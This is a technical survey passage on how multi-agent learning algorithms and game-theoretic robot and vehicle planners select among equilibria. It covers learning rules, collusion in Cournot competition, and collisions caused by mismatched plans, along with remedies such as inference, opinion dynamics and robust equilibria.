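Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in finite-horizon games by using an actor and a critic. For every state and time step, the actor stores a joint action and updates it with a one-step rule such as log-linear learning, using estimated Q-values as payoffs. The critic estimates those Q-values by averaging over the joint actions the actor uses at later steps.

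The proof works backward from the end of the game. At the last step the Q-values are just the rewards, so the stage game is fixed and the known result for one-step games applies. Once the actor spends nearly all its time at the selected joint action, the critic's averages approach that joint action's value. The stage game one step earlier is then nearly fixed as well, and the one-step result applies there. In the stag hunt at a temperature of 0.25, for example, the critic's average would be 3.02, close to the selected equilibrium's payoff of 3.

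The method's guarantee depends on the one-step rule. A Markov potential game has a potential function over joint policies, and when one player alone changes its policy, the potential changes by that player's gain. In such a game, log-linear learning selects the joint action with the highest potential at each state, given the selections at later steps. If all players have the same rewards, this produces the best joint policy for the whole game, because a better continuation is better for everyone.

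General-sum games need a different rule. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes earlier rules based on experimentation that select the welfare-maximising pure equilibrium in generic games that have one. Other rules select the joint action with the largest total payoff, even if it is not an equilibrium. These results' conditions must hold for the Q-values at every state, not just for the rewards. "Generic" also excludes exact ties, such as the one in the A/B game from step 2 of the Go/Stay game. In that game, log-linear learning would spend half its time at (A,A) and half at (B,B), so the critic's average would be 2 for each player, which neither equilibrium gives.

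Selecting an equilibrium at each state can miss one that pays both players more, as in the two-step game where switching equilibria raises each player's payoff from 4 to 7. This game is a Markov potential game because step 2 pays both players the same and the prisoner's dilemma at step 1 has a potential of 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 if one player defects and 2 if both do. The equilibrium that pays 7 each has a total potential of 0 + 3 = 3, and the one that pays 4 each has 2 + 3 = 5. Log-linear learning selects (A,A) in both states at step 2 and then mutual defection at step 1, so each player gets 4, as under the payoff-based rules in the previous section.

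The failure occurs because the framework selects the best option at each state after fixing the selections at later ones. It therefore cannot improve step 1 by accepting a worse selection in a state that the players will not reach. If some equilibrium had welfare at least as high as every other equilibrium's from every state, and there were no ties, backward induction with a welfare-maximising rule would find it, because at every step the rule selects the best stage equilibrium given the same continuation. This game has no such equilibrium. The cooperative equilibrium is best from the start, but it gives each player only 1 in the state that follows a defection, where another equilibrium gives each player 3.

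### Players that leave when they are doing badly

Wang and Wu's method, published in October 2026, selects among policies for the whole game. It applies to games with an infinite horizon and works in epochs, long periods in which every player holds its policy fixed. Each player has a belief about how the others act in every state and plays a smoothed best response to it, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some probability. An epoch goes as follows:

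1. The players play the game and record the states and either the others' actions or noisy signals of them.
2. At the end, each player decides at random whether to test its belief. The test compares how well the belief explains the data with how well the best possible explanation does.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes keeps it, except that with a small probability it explores by drawing a new one anyway.
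4. Each player adopts the smoothed best response to its current belief.

The probability of exploring is $\xi^{f_i(V_i)}$, where $V_i$ is the player's expected value under its belief, $f_i$ is an increasing function chosen by the designer, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks towards zero. A player with a higher expected value therefore explores less. If $\xi = 0.1$ and $f_i(V_i) = V_i$, a player with a value of 1 explores on average once in ten tests, and a player with a value of 3 once in a thousand.

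As $\xi$ shrinks, the stable outcomes are the approximate stationary equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed value $f_i(V_i)$ of any player. This is because only exploration can disturb the outcome when every belief is correct, and the player with the lowest transformed value is the most likely to explore. That player can draw a belief that leads it to act unexpectedly. Everyone's test then fails, everyone draws a new belief, and the group can land on any other equilibrium with no further resistance. The resistance of leaving an equilibrium is therefore its lowest transformed value, whatever the destination. A resistance tree leading to one equilibrium adds up the resistances of leaving all the others, so the tree with the lowest total leads to the equilibrium with the highest resistance to leaving.

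For example, suppose the players repeat the A/B game with the third option C from earlier. (A,A) gives payoffs (3, 1), (B,B) gives (1, 3), and (C,C) gives each player 1.9. If $f$ converts a value to an average payoff per step, the costs of leaving these equilibria are 1, 1 and 1.9, and the players settle on (C,C). (In every mixed equilibrium, some player gets less than 1.) This is the egalitarian rule from Correlated-Q learning, applied without anyone computing it.

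The functions $f_i$ can also favour one player. If player 1's function gives half its average payoff, the lowest transformed values become 1 for (A,A), 0.5 for (B,B) and 0.95 for (C,C), so the players settle on (A,A), player 1's favourite. Player 1 gains because the lower function makes it harder to satisfy. If different people own the learners, each owner has a reason to lower its learner's function, but if both halve their functions, the players return to (C,C).

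Exploration depends on a player's value from the start of the game, so a poor equilibrium in a rarely reached state hardly affects exploration. This method can therefore find the equilibrium that the state-by-state method missed. Suppose the two-step game from the previous section starts over after step 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. A player that cooperates loses 1 now and gains 1.8 in the next step, so cooperation at step 1 followed by (A,A) is still an equilibrium, supported by the threat of (B,B). It gives each player 6.7 per round of the game, compared with 3.7 for mutual defection followed by (A,A), so players that satisfy the theorem's conditions settle close to it. They also can't renegotiate the punishment during an epoch, because their policies are fixed until it ends.

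### Longer memory and collusion

The same method applies to a repeated game if the state is a record of the last $L$ public signals. Wang and Wu prove that a longer record never lowers the selected minimum transformed value, because players with a record of $L+1$ signals can ignore the oldest one, so every outcome available with the shorter record is still available.

Their main application is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-step equilibrium each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, which maximizes their combined profit. But if one firm raises its output to 4 or 5 while the other stays at 3, it earns 20, so 3 each is not a one-step equilibrium.

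Firms that remember two periods can sustain collusion by producing 4 each for two periods after any deviation. A deviating firm gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so deviating is unprofitable if the discount factor is above 0.62. Producing 4 forever is also an equilibrium, and theories of repeated games don't determine which of the two the firms will reach.

Wang and Wu's theorem answers this question for firms that use their learning rule and share an exploration function. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, there are learning parameters for which the worst-off firm earns more in every stable outcome than the worst-off firm does in the one-step equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to the highest that an equal division of output allows, which is 18 each in the example.

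The rule does not include joint profit and the firms do not communicate, but they collude because a firm that earns 18 is less likely to explore than one that earns 16. This outcome is best for the firms, but their customers now buy 6 units at a price of 6 instead of 8 units at a price of 4. Customers lose benefits worth 14 per period, while the two firms together gain 4. A designer who rates a selection rule only by the players' welfare would count this as a success, because the customers are not players.

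The theorem is weak evidence about pricing software in use because it concerns one learning rule in a limit. Wang and Wu list the practical obstacles: the players need a model of the game, they have to start and end their epochs together, and the number of states grows with the length of the record. If each firm in the example can choose any whole output from 0 to 12, a record of two periods gives 28,731 states. The epochs can also be very long. For a game with one state and two players with two actions each, Wang and Wu's bound requires epochs of over a trillion steps if the smallest probability of any action is 0.01 and a wrong belief can exceed the tolerance by as little as 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, and the tests might work with far fewer steps.

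### Optimism when interests coincide

Selection is easier if the players agree on which outcome is best. *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) gave the first algorithm proved to reach an optimal equilibrium in every team Markov game, in which all players receive the same expected payoff. Its example is a one-step game with three players and three actions each. Three joint actions give a payoff of 10, six give 5, and the other eighteen give −20. All nine joint actions with positive payoffs are equilibria, and no earlier method was guaranteed to reach one with a payoff of 10.

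The algorithm replaces the stage game with a virtual one that pays 1 for every optimal joint action and 0 for everything else, so the equilibria that paid 5 now pay 0. Each player draws a sample of recent plays from memory and chooses a best response to it. To avoid drifting between equally good options, each player repeats its part of the most recent optimal joint action once its sample shows that the others are playing their parts.

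Noise makes this harder, because players who estimate the payoffs of two equally good joint actions from separate noisy data may never find them tied. The algorithm therefore treats all joint actions within a small tolerance of the best as optimal, and shrinks the tolerance more slowly than the estimation errors. This removes the jumps that occur in Nash Q-learning near a tie, but it works only because the players share one payoff. In the A/B game, treating (A,A) and (B,B) as equally good would ignore the players' disagreement about which is better.

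Twenty years later, *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2023) adapted the idea to neural networks. The method applies to no-conflict games, in which players may have different rewards but all prefer the same outcome. During training, an ordinary learner averages over its partners' current behaviour. In the stag hunt, if the partner acts at random, the stag has an expected reward of 2.5 and the hare 3, so both learners drift towards the hare. A Pareto Actor-Critic learner instead assumes that its partners will choose the actions that are best for it, which raises the stag's expected reward to 4.

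This assumption, which Friend-Q also makes, is correct in a no-conflict game once every agent makes it. In experiments the method earned higher returns than seven other algorithms and found the best equilibrium in a range of one-step games. An extension based on graph neural networks handles larger numbers of agents. But in the A/B game the method would fail as Friend-Q does.

*Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that any algorithm in which each agent optimises only its own reward can converge to a suboptimal outcome, even when the rewards are cooperative. It proposes that agents also take one another's rewards into account, and argues that optimism can't replace doing so.

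### Maximising welfare under a regret limit

In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) aim for correlated equilibria with high welfare in games with conflicts of interest. A player's swap regret is what it would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. If every player's average swap regret falls to zero in a repeated game, the empirical distribution of joint actions approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Low regret alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so the method maximises the sum of the players' Q-values subject to a limit on each player's regret.

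The method estimates swap regret with a neural network that sees all the agents' information during training and predicts the regrets of all alternative actions at once. Calculating swap regret directly would require replaying the game with every alternative action. A penalty on each agent's regret rises when the regret exceeds the limit of 0.15 and falls otherwise. At first, the method switches this penalty off and encourages random actions, because agents cannot learn the regret for actions they have never tried.

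Lee and colleagues argue that the distance from a correlated equilibrium is proportional to the network's error, the regret limit and the remaining randomness of the policies. Their argument comes from repeated one-step games. When there are many states, they use gains from single-step deviations as an approximation.

The experiments began with three two-player games, with 1,000 training episodes of 25 steps in each. In a stag hunt where a lone stag hunter gets 0, the new method reached the stag equilibrium, while the other methods tended towards the hare equilibrium. By the resistance calculation, log-linear learning would select the hare equilibrium even more strongly than before, because a player now loses 3 by leaving it and still loses only 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium.

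In a prisoner's dilemma, the method reached mutual cooperation, although each player would gain 2 by defecting, far above the regret limit. When the game's length is known, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is therefore a high-welfare outcome but not an equilibrium, unless the network's predictions included a later punishment for defecting. This result suggests that optimizing for welfare can lead the method to violate its stability condition.

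Larger tests used simulated particles that move in a plane and a game called Harvest, with five runs for each method. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so agents that pick greedily ruin the supply for everyone. The results for 10,000 episodes of 500 steps were:

| Method | Total reward | Inequality (Gini) | Reward adjusted for inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 ± 3.5 | 0.26 | 99.4 ± 2.7 |
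| MAPPO | 116.6 ± 8.0 | 0.18 | 95.5 ± 7.6 |
| QMIX | 94.5 ± 25.1 | 0.40 | 59.3 ± 18.3 |

MAPPO trains each agent's policy with a shared critic, and QMIX combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. The new method collected 15% more apples than MAPPO but shared them less equally. On the adjusted measure, its lead over MAPPO was smaller than the variation across MAPPO's runs.

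Results in the particle games are also mixed. In a cooperative task where agents have to cover landmarks, the new method had the highest reward, −42.2 against −53.6 for the next best, but ten times the regret of COMA, which scored −91.2. In a chasing game, it reduced the gap between the agents' regrets from over 2,000 to 54. Lee and colleagues interpret the large gaps under the other methods as a sign of winner-takes-all behaviour. But MAPPO's reward in that game was far higher, 227.7 against 12.6. When Lee and colleagues removed the regret penalty, the average reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9, with a spread of about 7 in both cases, so this test doesn't show that the penalty improves rewards.

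The agents train together, but each acts on its own observations afterwards. If they have no common signal when they act, their random choices are independent, and a correlated equilibrium with independent choices is a Nash equilibrium. The advantage of correlation therefore depends on whether the agents' observations overlap enough to serve as a signal.

### When the learners differ

All these guarantees assume that the players use the same kind of rule and that there is a good deal of coordination. In log-linear learning, only one player reconsiders at a time. Wang and Wu's players test their beliefs at the end of each shared epoch, and Lee and colleagues train all the agents with one critic.

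Even a small difference in settings can change which equilibrium is selected. In the A/B game, log-linear learners with equal temperatures divide their time equally between (A,A) and (B,B). If player 1's temperature is 0.25 and player 2's is 0.5, they spend about 85% of the time at (B,B), player 2's favourite, and 13% at (A,A). Each player is more likely to err at the equilibrium where it gets only 1, and player 2's higher temperature makes it err more readily there than player 1, so play leaves (A,A) more easily than (B,B). The outcome favours the more erratic player, as it favoured the more restless one under Wang and Wu's rule.

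Player 1 does even better by always playing A, because player 2 soon learns to play A too and player 1 gets 3. But if each player always plays its own preferred action, both get 0 forever. Stastny and colleagues' agents failed in the same way after learning different standards of cooperation. A rule that leads to a good equilibrium when everyone uses it therefore doesn't protect against partners that use another rule, and may reward them.

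Researchers know less about learners that share nothing. Donmez and colleagues study agents that see only the state and their own payoffs. Each agent updates its estimates of action values quickly, its policy more slowly, and its estimates of state values most slowly, so the game appears nearly fixed to the agent as it learns. They prove that these agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in identical-interest games with any number of players. The error is proportional to how often the agents explore. Identical-interest games can have equilibria with different values, and the proof doesn't show that the agents reach the best one. For general-sum games, most of the work they survey aims for coarse correlated equilibria, and the convergence results they cite for Nash equilibria require extra structure, such as symmetry between the players or a potential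 function.

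## Robots and vehicles that each compute their own equilibrium

Two cars that meet at a junction don't have time to learn how to share it, so many robot planners treat the meeting as a game and solve it on the spot. In game-theoretic motion planning, each robot computes an equilibrium that contains a path for itself and for each nearby agent. It follows its own path for a moment, observes where the others have gone, and solves the game again.

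Some planners first predict what others will do and then plan around the prediction. They ignore how others would react, so a car may never merge into heavy traffic because it predicts no gap. Computing an equilibrium fixes this by accounting for how the drivers behind adjust to the merging car as it adjusts to them. But each robot solves the game on its own computer, so two robots can choose different equilibria.

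### One planner's search

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that looks for the equilibrium with the lowest overall cost. It works on a map of each robot's possible states (position, heading, speed and steering angle) and the one-second motions that connect them. A robot's cost is its travel time plus a penalty for getting close to other robots.

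The planner extends joint paths one second at a time, starting with the most promising. It discards a joint path and all its continuations if any robot could lower its cost by switching to another path that reaches the same state in the same number of steps, while the others kept theirs. This is safe because the robot could make the same switch in any continuation and lower its total cost. The check is weaker than the usual Nash condition, which also covers switches to paths that end in a different state.

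The overall cost is a weighted sum of the robots' costs, and the weights select the equilibrium. At a four-way junction, Robot 1 crosses first if its weight is at least one-half, and otherwise Robot 2 does. The planner solved two-robot problems within a few seconds on a laptop, but one racetrack problem with three robots took almost nine minutes.

Engle and colleagues argue that robots minimising the same overall cost will reach the same equilibrium, since under mild conditions there is only one best solution. At a symmetric junction with equal weights there are two best solutions, and the planner happens to choose the one that sends Robot 1 first. If each car's software labels its own car Robot 1, both cars will go first.

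### Why left and right are separate equilibria

Two robots that meet head-on can pass on the left or on the right. Any gradual change from one solution to the other goes through a plan in which they collide. A solver that improves a plan by small changes therefore stays on the side where it started. It finds a local equilibrium, in which no robot gains from a small change to its own plan.

Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, give a one-step example. Two robots start at the same point on a line and choose moves $x$ and $y$ to minimise a shared cost:

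$$\tfrac12(x^2+y^2) + e^{-\left(\frac{x-y}{1.5}\right)^2}.$$

The first term penalizes movement and the second penalizes closeness. The lowest cost is 0.886, when the robots each move about 0.57 in opposite directions, which they can do in two ways. Staying put has a cost of 1 and is also an equilibrium. If one robot moves a small distance $t$ alone, the movement term rises by $0.5t^2$ and the closeness term falls by only about $0.44t^2$. If both move $t$ in opposite directions, the movement term rises by twice as much, but the gap between them also doubles, so the closeness term falls by about $1.78t^2$. Moving a small distance therefore lowers the cost only if both robots do it.

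If each robot carries out its part of a different good solution, both move the same way and the cost is 1.32, higher than at any of these equilibria. If each robot tossed its own coin to choose between the two good solutions, the cost would average 1.1, so they would do better to stay put.

The number of local equilibria grows quickly with the number of robots. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulated players whose straight paths to their goals cross. With two players they found two equilibria, one for each order of crossing, and the player who goes first does slightly better. With three players they found eight. In two of these, everyone circles in the same direction, clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. In the other six, the players cross one after another, with one equilibrium for each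 possible order.

Their solver starts from a guess at everyone's strategy and simulates the resulting motion. It approximates the game near that motion with a simpler one that it can solve exactly, then repeats the process with the solution as its new guess. Different initial guesses can lead to different equilibria, although the same guess always leads to the same one. In a narrow overtaking manoeuvre studied by Engle and colleagues, a local solver that starts from a plan to stay behind returns a plan to stay behind, while their global search finds an equilibrium in which the car overtakes. Two robots with the same model of the same situation can therefore compute different equilibria because their solvers started from different guesses.

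### Collisions between incompatible plans

Engle and colleagues tested what happens when robots follow paths from different equilibria. In the first test, each robot computed its path once and followed it to the end, and the robots collided in most cases.

In the second test, each robot observed the others' positions at every step and solved the game again, always selecting the equilibrium that was best for itself, which is the libertarian rule from Correlated-Q learning. The robots collided in almost all scenarios, including a merge across a three-lane highway and an overtaking manoeuvre through the oncoming lane. Mismatched plans worked about as well as shared ones only in rare cases with simple geometry, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack. Engle and colleagues report no counts or collision rates, so the tests show that replanning doesn't reliably prevent these collisions,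 but not how often it fails.

Replanning failed because it updates each robot's knowledge of where the others are but not of which equilibrium they are following. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 10 metres per second, each 30 metres away. If they can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the limit in Engle and colleagues' experiments, each needs 10 metres to stop. For the first two seconds, each car can keep choosing the equilibrium in which it goes and the other brakes, since the other still has room to brake and would rather brake than crash. Seeing that the other car hasn't braked yet doesn't rule out a plan in which it brakes later. Cars that replan ten times a second will compute the same incompatible plans 20 times, and then neither will be able to stop before the crossing.

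Changing plans isn't enough to coordinate the cars either. If each car gives way after seeing that the other has not, both brake, and if each then takes the other's braking as permission to go, both go again. Players in the repeated A/B game could keep trying until they matched by chance, but here one mismatch can cause a crash.

### A pursuer that chases the wrong model

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how mismatched equilibria also corrupt a robot's beliefs about its surroundings. Two simulated drones play tag, and each sees the other clearly only inside its camera's field of view. Each drone keeps 1,000 particles, which are possible combinations of both drones' positions and past observations. At every step, it computes an equilibrium for both drones and moves the particles forward as if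 both were following that equilibrium.

In one failure, the pursuer found an equilibrium in which the evading drone turns right at the boundary of the play area, while the evader found one in which it turns left. The evader turned left but the pursuer's particles turned right, so the pursuer chased the wrong position.

The drones' equilibria need not be interchangeable, even though tag is almost a zero-sum game and the equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. That result applies to full equilibria, whereas the drones don't randomise and use gradient steps that may reach only local equilibria. Each drone also incurs its own penalty for leaving the play area, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum.

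A drone uses its own observations to correct only about a tenth of its particles. The opponent doesn't know what the drone has seen, so if the drone relied fully on those observations, it would plan against an opponent that knows more than the real one does.

Krusniak and colleagues address this by solving the game several times and moving a different group of particles according to each solution. If one group matches what the opponent does, it gradually gains weight as observations arrive. Using more solutions helped both drones and improved their estimates of each other's position, while using too few favoured the evader. However, a single plan takes more than eight seconds, because it needs 100 gradient steps of about 0.085 seconds per player. Each drone also still takes its own action from the first solution it finds, so the method improves its estimate of the opponent's position without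 directly making the two plans compatible.

### Inferring the equilibrium from motion

Peters and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, in which a robot works out which equilibrium the others are following and joins it. They assume that the people nearby have already agreed among themselves, through cues the robot can't read. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many random guesses at everyone's strategies, 50 for three players, and solves the game from each one. Each solution is a hypothesis about what the group is doing.
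2. After each time step of 0.1 seconds, it compares every hypothesis's prediction with what happened and lowers the weight of those that predicted badly.
3. It updates each solution from the new positions and merges those that have become the same.
4. It plays its own part in the hypothesis with the most weight.

Evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a person brakes at 1 metre per second squared under one equilibrium and accelerates at the same rate under another. After 0.1 seconds the predicted speeds differ by only 0.2 metres per second. With the error variance of 0.1 used in the experiments, one step multiplies the odds in favour of the correct hypothesis by about 1.2. After one second the odds are about 7 to 1, and after two seconds about 55 to 1. A robot that has to commit within half a second is still close to guessing.

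In 100 simulations with three players, inferring the equilibrium lowered costs for the robot and both other players, compared with picking one at random and keeping it. The method ran in nearly real time, taking just under 2 milliseconds to update a solution. With five players, it needed 150 hypotheses and averaged 3.2 seconds per step. It can't infer an equilibrium that none of its initial guesses led to, so the guesses have to cover everything the people might do.

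Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, address how a robot can choose an equilibrium before it has enough evidence of which one a person is following. A robot arm and a person reach for separate objects on a shared surface, and the planner multiplies two probabilities for each equilibrium. The first comes from a social norm that favours letting the arm with the shortest clear path go first. The second starts out equal for all equilibria and rises for those that resemble the person's movements so far. The robot therefore follows the norm at first but gives way to a person who consistently ignores it. With simulated partners that were defensive, selfish or norm-following, the robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner.

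Inferring the other's intentions works best when only one side does it. If two cars both wait to see what the other intends, neither reveals much. If both then adapt, they can swap roles and remain mismatched. Peters and colleagues avoid this by having the robot follow the people's lead.

### Paying to communicate

Robots on the same team can agree on a plan by talking, but a communication link may be costly or only sometimes available. Probine and colleagues ask at which steps a team should use it. Their method has three stages:

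1. Find many equilibria by starting a solver from random points.
2. For each equilibrium and each run of consecutive steps, test whether the robots could lower the shared cost by making small changes to their moves in those steps together. If they could, planning jointly during that run would rule the equilibrium out.
3. Choose how likely the team is to communicate during each run, balancing the average cost of the remaining equilibria against a communication cost that grows with the length of the run.

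The test has to cover whole runs. In one three-step example, no small joint change to any two steps helps, but a change to all three does.

The experiments extend the two-robot problem on a line to several moves. With six moves, some equilibria are inefficient because the robots swap sides needlessly. The best policy mostly uses short runs of communication that include steps 4 and 5, since planning jointly in those two steps is enough to eliminate the swap. With ten moves there are more bad equilibria, including one in which the robots swap sides twice, and the team communicates from step 3 to step 8. Continuous communication is therefore unnecessary in these examples, but they involve only two robots moving along a line.

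The calculation probably understates the value of communicating because it averages over equilibria, which assumes that robots that don't communicate still end up in the same one. In the one-step example, the three equilibria have an average cost of 0.92, but the cost is 1.32 when the robots follow different good equilibria. The method also depends on a single shared objective, which determines when the robots communicate and leaves them nothing to bargain over when they do.

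### Opinions that break ties

If two cars with the same software meet in mirror-image positions and neither randomises, they choose the same action, so they can't take different roles. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that works for identical cars and for cars with different preferences. Each car keeps every acceptable outcome open and lets the cars' motion determine which one occurs.

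Their simplest example has two robots and two charging bays, and the robots must choose different bays. Each robot has an opinion $z$, and goes left if it is positive and right if it is negative. The opinions change according to

$$\dot z_1 = -3z_1 + 3\tanh\big(3(z_1-z_2)\big), \qquad \dot z_2 = -3z_2 + 3\tanh\big(3(z_2-z_1)\big),$$

where $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Subtracting the equations shows how the difference $w = z_1 - z_2$ changes: $\dot w = -3w + 6\tanh(3w)$, which is close to $15w$ when $w$ is small. Any tiny difference therefore grows exponentially until one opinion is near 1 and the other near −1. Perfectly equal opinions would stay equal, but noise makes this unlikely in practice. The noise acts like a shared coin, because both robots respond to the same difference, with opposite signs.

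This works without a communication channel if each robot can estimate the other's opinion from its motion. Qi and colleagues do this for cars by comparing the other car's velocity with the velocity each of its possible manoeuvres would produce.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on two cars that meet in a narrow corridor with one place to pull aside. The cars move on a three-by-three grid, and each loses 1 per step and 100 for a collision, and gains 20 for reaching its goal. The planner finds every pure equilibrium at each state and passes the average of their values back to earlier states. In Hu and Wellman's grid with a shared goal, this kind of averaging made colliding again look better than giving way. The corridor game is less exposed to that problem because a collision carries a penalty of 100 and ends the encounter. But Qi and colleagues have to assume that the computation converges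 and leaves a pure equilibrium at every state.

They then paired four kinds of car. Cars A and B were each committed to one of the two equilibria, a third kind gave right of way to whichever car was closer to the conflict area, and the fourth used opinions. Each pairing had 100 runs, with these success rates:

| Vehicle 1 | Against A | Against B | Against the right-of-way rule | Against opinions |
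|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Committed to B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Right-of-way rule | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The right-of-way rule failed in 24% of runs even when both cars used it. When the cars were almost equally close, noise and delay sometimes led them to different answers. A shared selection rule is therefore not enough if each car applies it to its own measurements.

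Qi and colleagues also simulated two robot arms that sorted cubes across a shared table. With opinions, the arms succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 11 when one arm always had priority and 3 with no coordination. Ten simulated cars reached their goals in a small street network without collisions or deadlocks, but each car met at most one other at a time. The theory covers only two agents choosing between two options. With three cars, the opinions might not settle into compatible roles.

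The method can fail when robots have strong preferences. An opinion equation can include a preference for one role as a bias inside the $\tanh$ term. If both charging robots have the same bias $b$ towards the left bay, a small difference between their opinions grows only if $18/\cosh^2 b$ is above 3, which requires $b$ to be below about 1.54. With a stronger bias, the difference shrinks and both robots go left. Car owners still have a reason to add a bias, because a car that uses opinions gives way to one that is committed to going first. If every owner did so, the cars would be back in the case where 0% of runs succeeded.

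### Planning for a partner that departs from equilibrium

A robot can also choose a plan that does little harm if the other robot does something unexpected. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player makes the best choice against the worst behaviour within a set distance of what the others are expected to do. When that distance is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium. When it is large enough, each player protects itself against anything the others might do.

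In their example, a car approaches a family that wants to cross the road. The payoffs below list the car's first. The −50 and −100 for a full-speed collision come from the paper, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| | Wait | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Slow down | 8, −1 | −5, −20 |
| Stop | 0, −1 | 0, 5 |

The pure Nash equilibria are (Keep speed, Wait) and (Stop, Cross). Slowing down while the family waits isn't one, because if the family is certain to wait, the car gains 2 by keeping its speed. Now suppose that each player allows for a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ that the other switches to any other action. If the family is expected to wait, keeping speed gives the car at least $10-60\varepsilon$ and slowing down gives it at least $8-13\varepsilon$. Slowing down therefore has the better worst-case payoff once $\varepsilon$ is above about 4.3%.

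At $\varepsilon$ = 5%, (Stop, Cross) is also a robust equilibrium, so the players can still be mismatched, but caution reduces the damage. If the car slows down and the family crosses, the car gets −5 instead of −50 and the family −20 instead of −100. Above about 5.7%, the family no longer crosses even if it expects the car to stop. Slowing down while the family waits is then the only robust equilibrium, so the players no longer need to select one.

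Lanzetti and colleagues prove that strategically robust equilibria exist whenever mixed Nash equilibria do, and that finding one is no harder in the worst case than finding a mixed Nash equilibrium. In their experiments with small matrix games, congestion games and Cournot competition, robust equilibria often gave every player a higher payoff than Nash equilibria did. These games have only one step, so a vehicle would have to apply the idea to entire paths. It would also have to choose how cautious to be, since too much caution would leave it stopped.

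### What each remedy assumes

None of the remedies works with an arbitrary stranger. They differ in what the robots must know beforehand and what the other side must do:

| Remedy | Shared knowledge | Communication | What the other side must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same overall cost (Engle and colleagues) | All costs, weights and the tie-break | None | Run the same selection rule |
| Inference (Peters and colleagues) | Everyone's goals and costs | None | Follow an equilibrium the robot has found, and lead |
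| Norm and inference (Bansal and colleagues) | Goals, costs and a social norm | None | Follow the norm or show a steady preference |
| Timed communication (Probine and colleagues) | One common objective | At chosen steps | Belong to the same team |
| Opinions (Qi and colleagues) | Goals, acceptable outcomes and how roles pair up | None, but motion must be visible | Aim for one of the acceptable outcomes |
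| Robust equilibrium (Lanzetti and colleagues) | All payoffs | None | Stay near the expected behaviour |

Requiring a robot to know the other players' goals is a stronger assumption than it appears. A car that slows down before a junction may be giving way or preparing to turn. A robot that is wrong about the car's goal can mistake the slowing for yielding and pull out in front of it. Peters and colleagues suggest inferring objectives in the same way as equilibria, but that would multiply the number of hypotheses, and the computation already takes seconds per step with five players.

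Identical software would provide much of the shared knowledge listed in the table, and a single company could install it in its whole fleet. But it would not help when one of those cars meets a cyclist or another manufacturer's car. Only the inference and opinion methods have results against partners that use different rules, and in Qi and colleagues' tests those partners still aimed for one of the same two outcomes.

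### How much the simulations say about people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations in which the other agents behave as the method assumes. In Peters and colleagues' experiments, the simulated people play equilibria that the robot's own solver computed, and the robot knows their goals and costs. Real people may have no equilibrium in mind, or may change their plans halfway. Peters and colleagues listed a study with people as future work.

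Bansal and colleagues ran a study with human participants. Each person controlled one arm in the simulated sorting task, alongside another person or a robot, and the proposed robot performed about as well as a human partner. This is the most direct evidence here that people respond well to a robot that infers their preferred equilibrium. But the task was slow and repetitive compared with driving, and collisions between the simulated arms carried no risk of injury.

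Even a method that succeeds in all 100 runs could have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, since a method with that rate would have about a 5% chance of 100 successes in a row. At that rate, a car with 50 such encounters a day would fail more than once a day on average, even if real traffic were exactly like the simulation.

Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria may explain accidents in which a human driver misjudges another's path or speed. They cite official reports that attribute at least 13% of accidents in the United States and 11% of fatal accidents in Britain to such misjudgments. These categories are too broad to support that explanation, because a driver who underestimates an approaching car's speed may have had no disagreement with the other driver about who should go first. Distinguishing misperception from mismatched equilibria would require evidence of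 what each driver expected the other to do, which accident statistics of this kind don't record.
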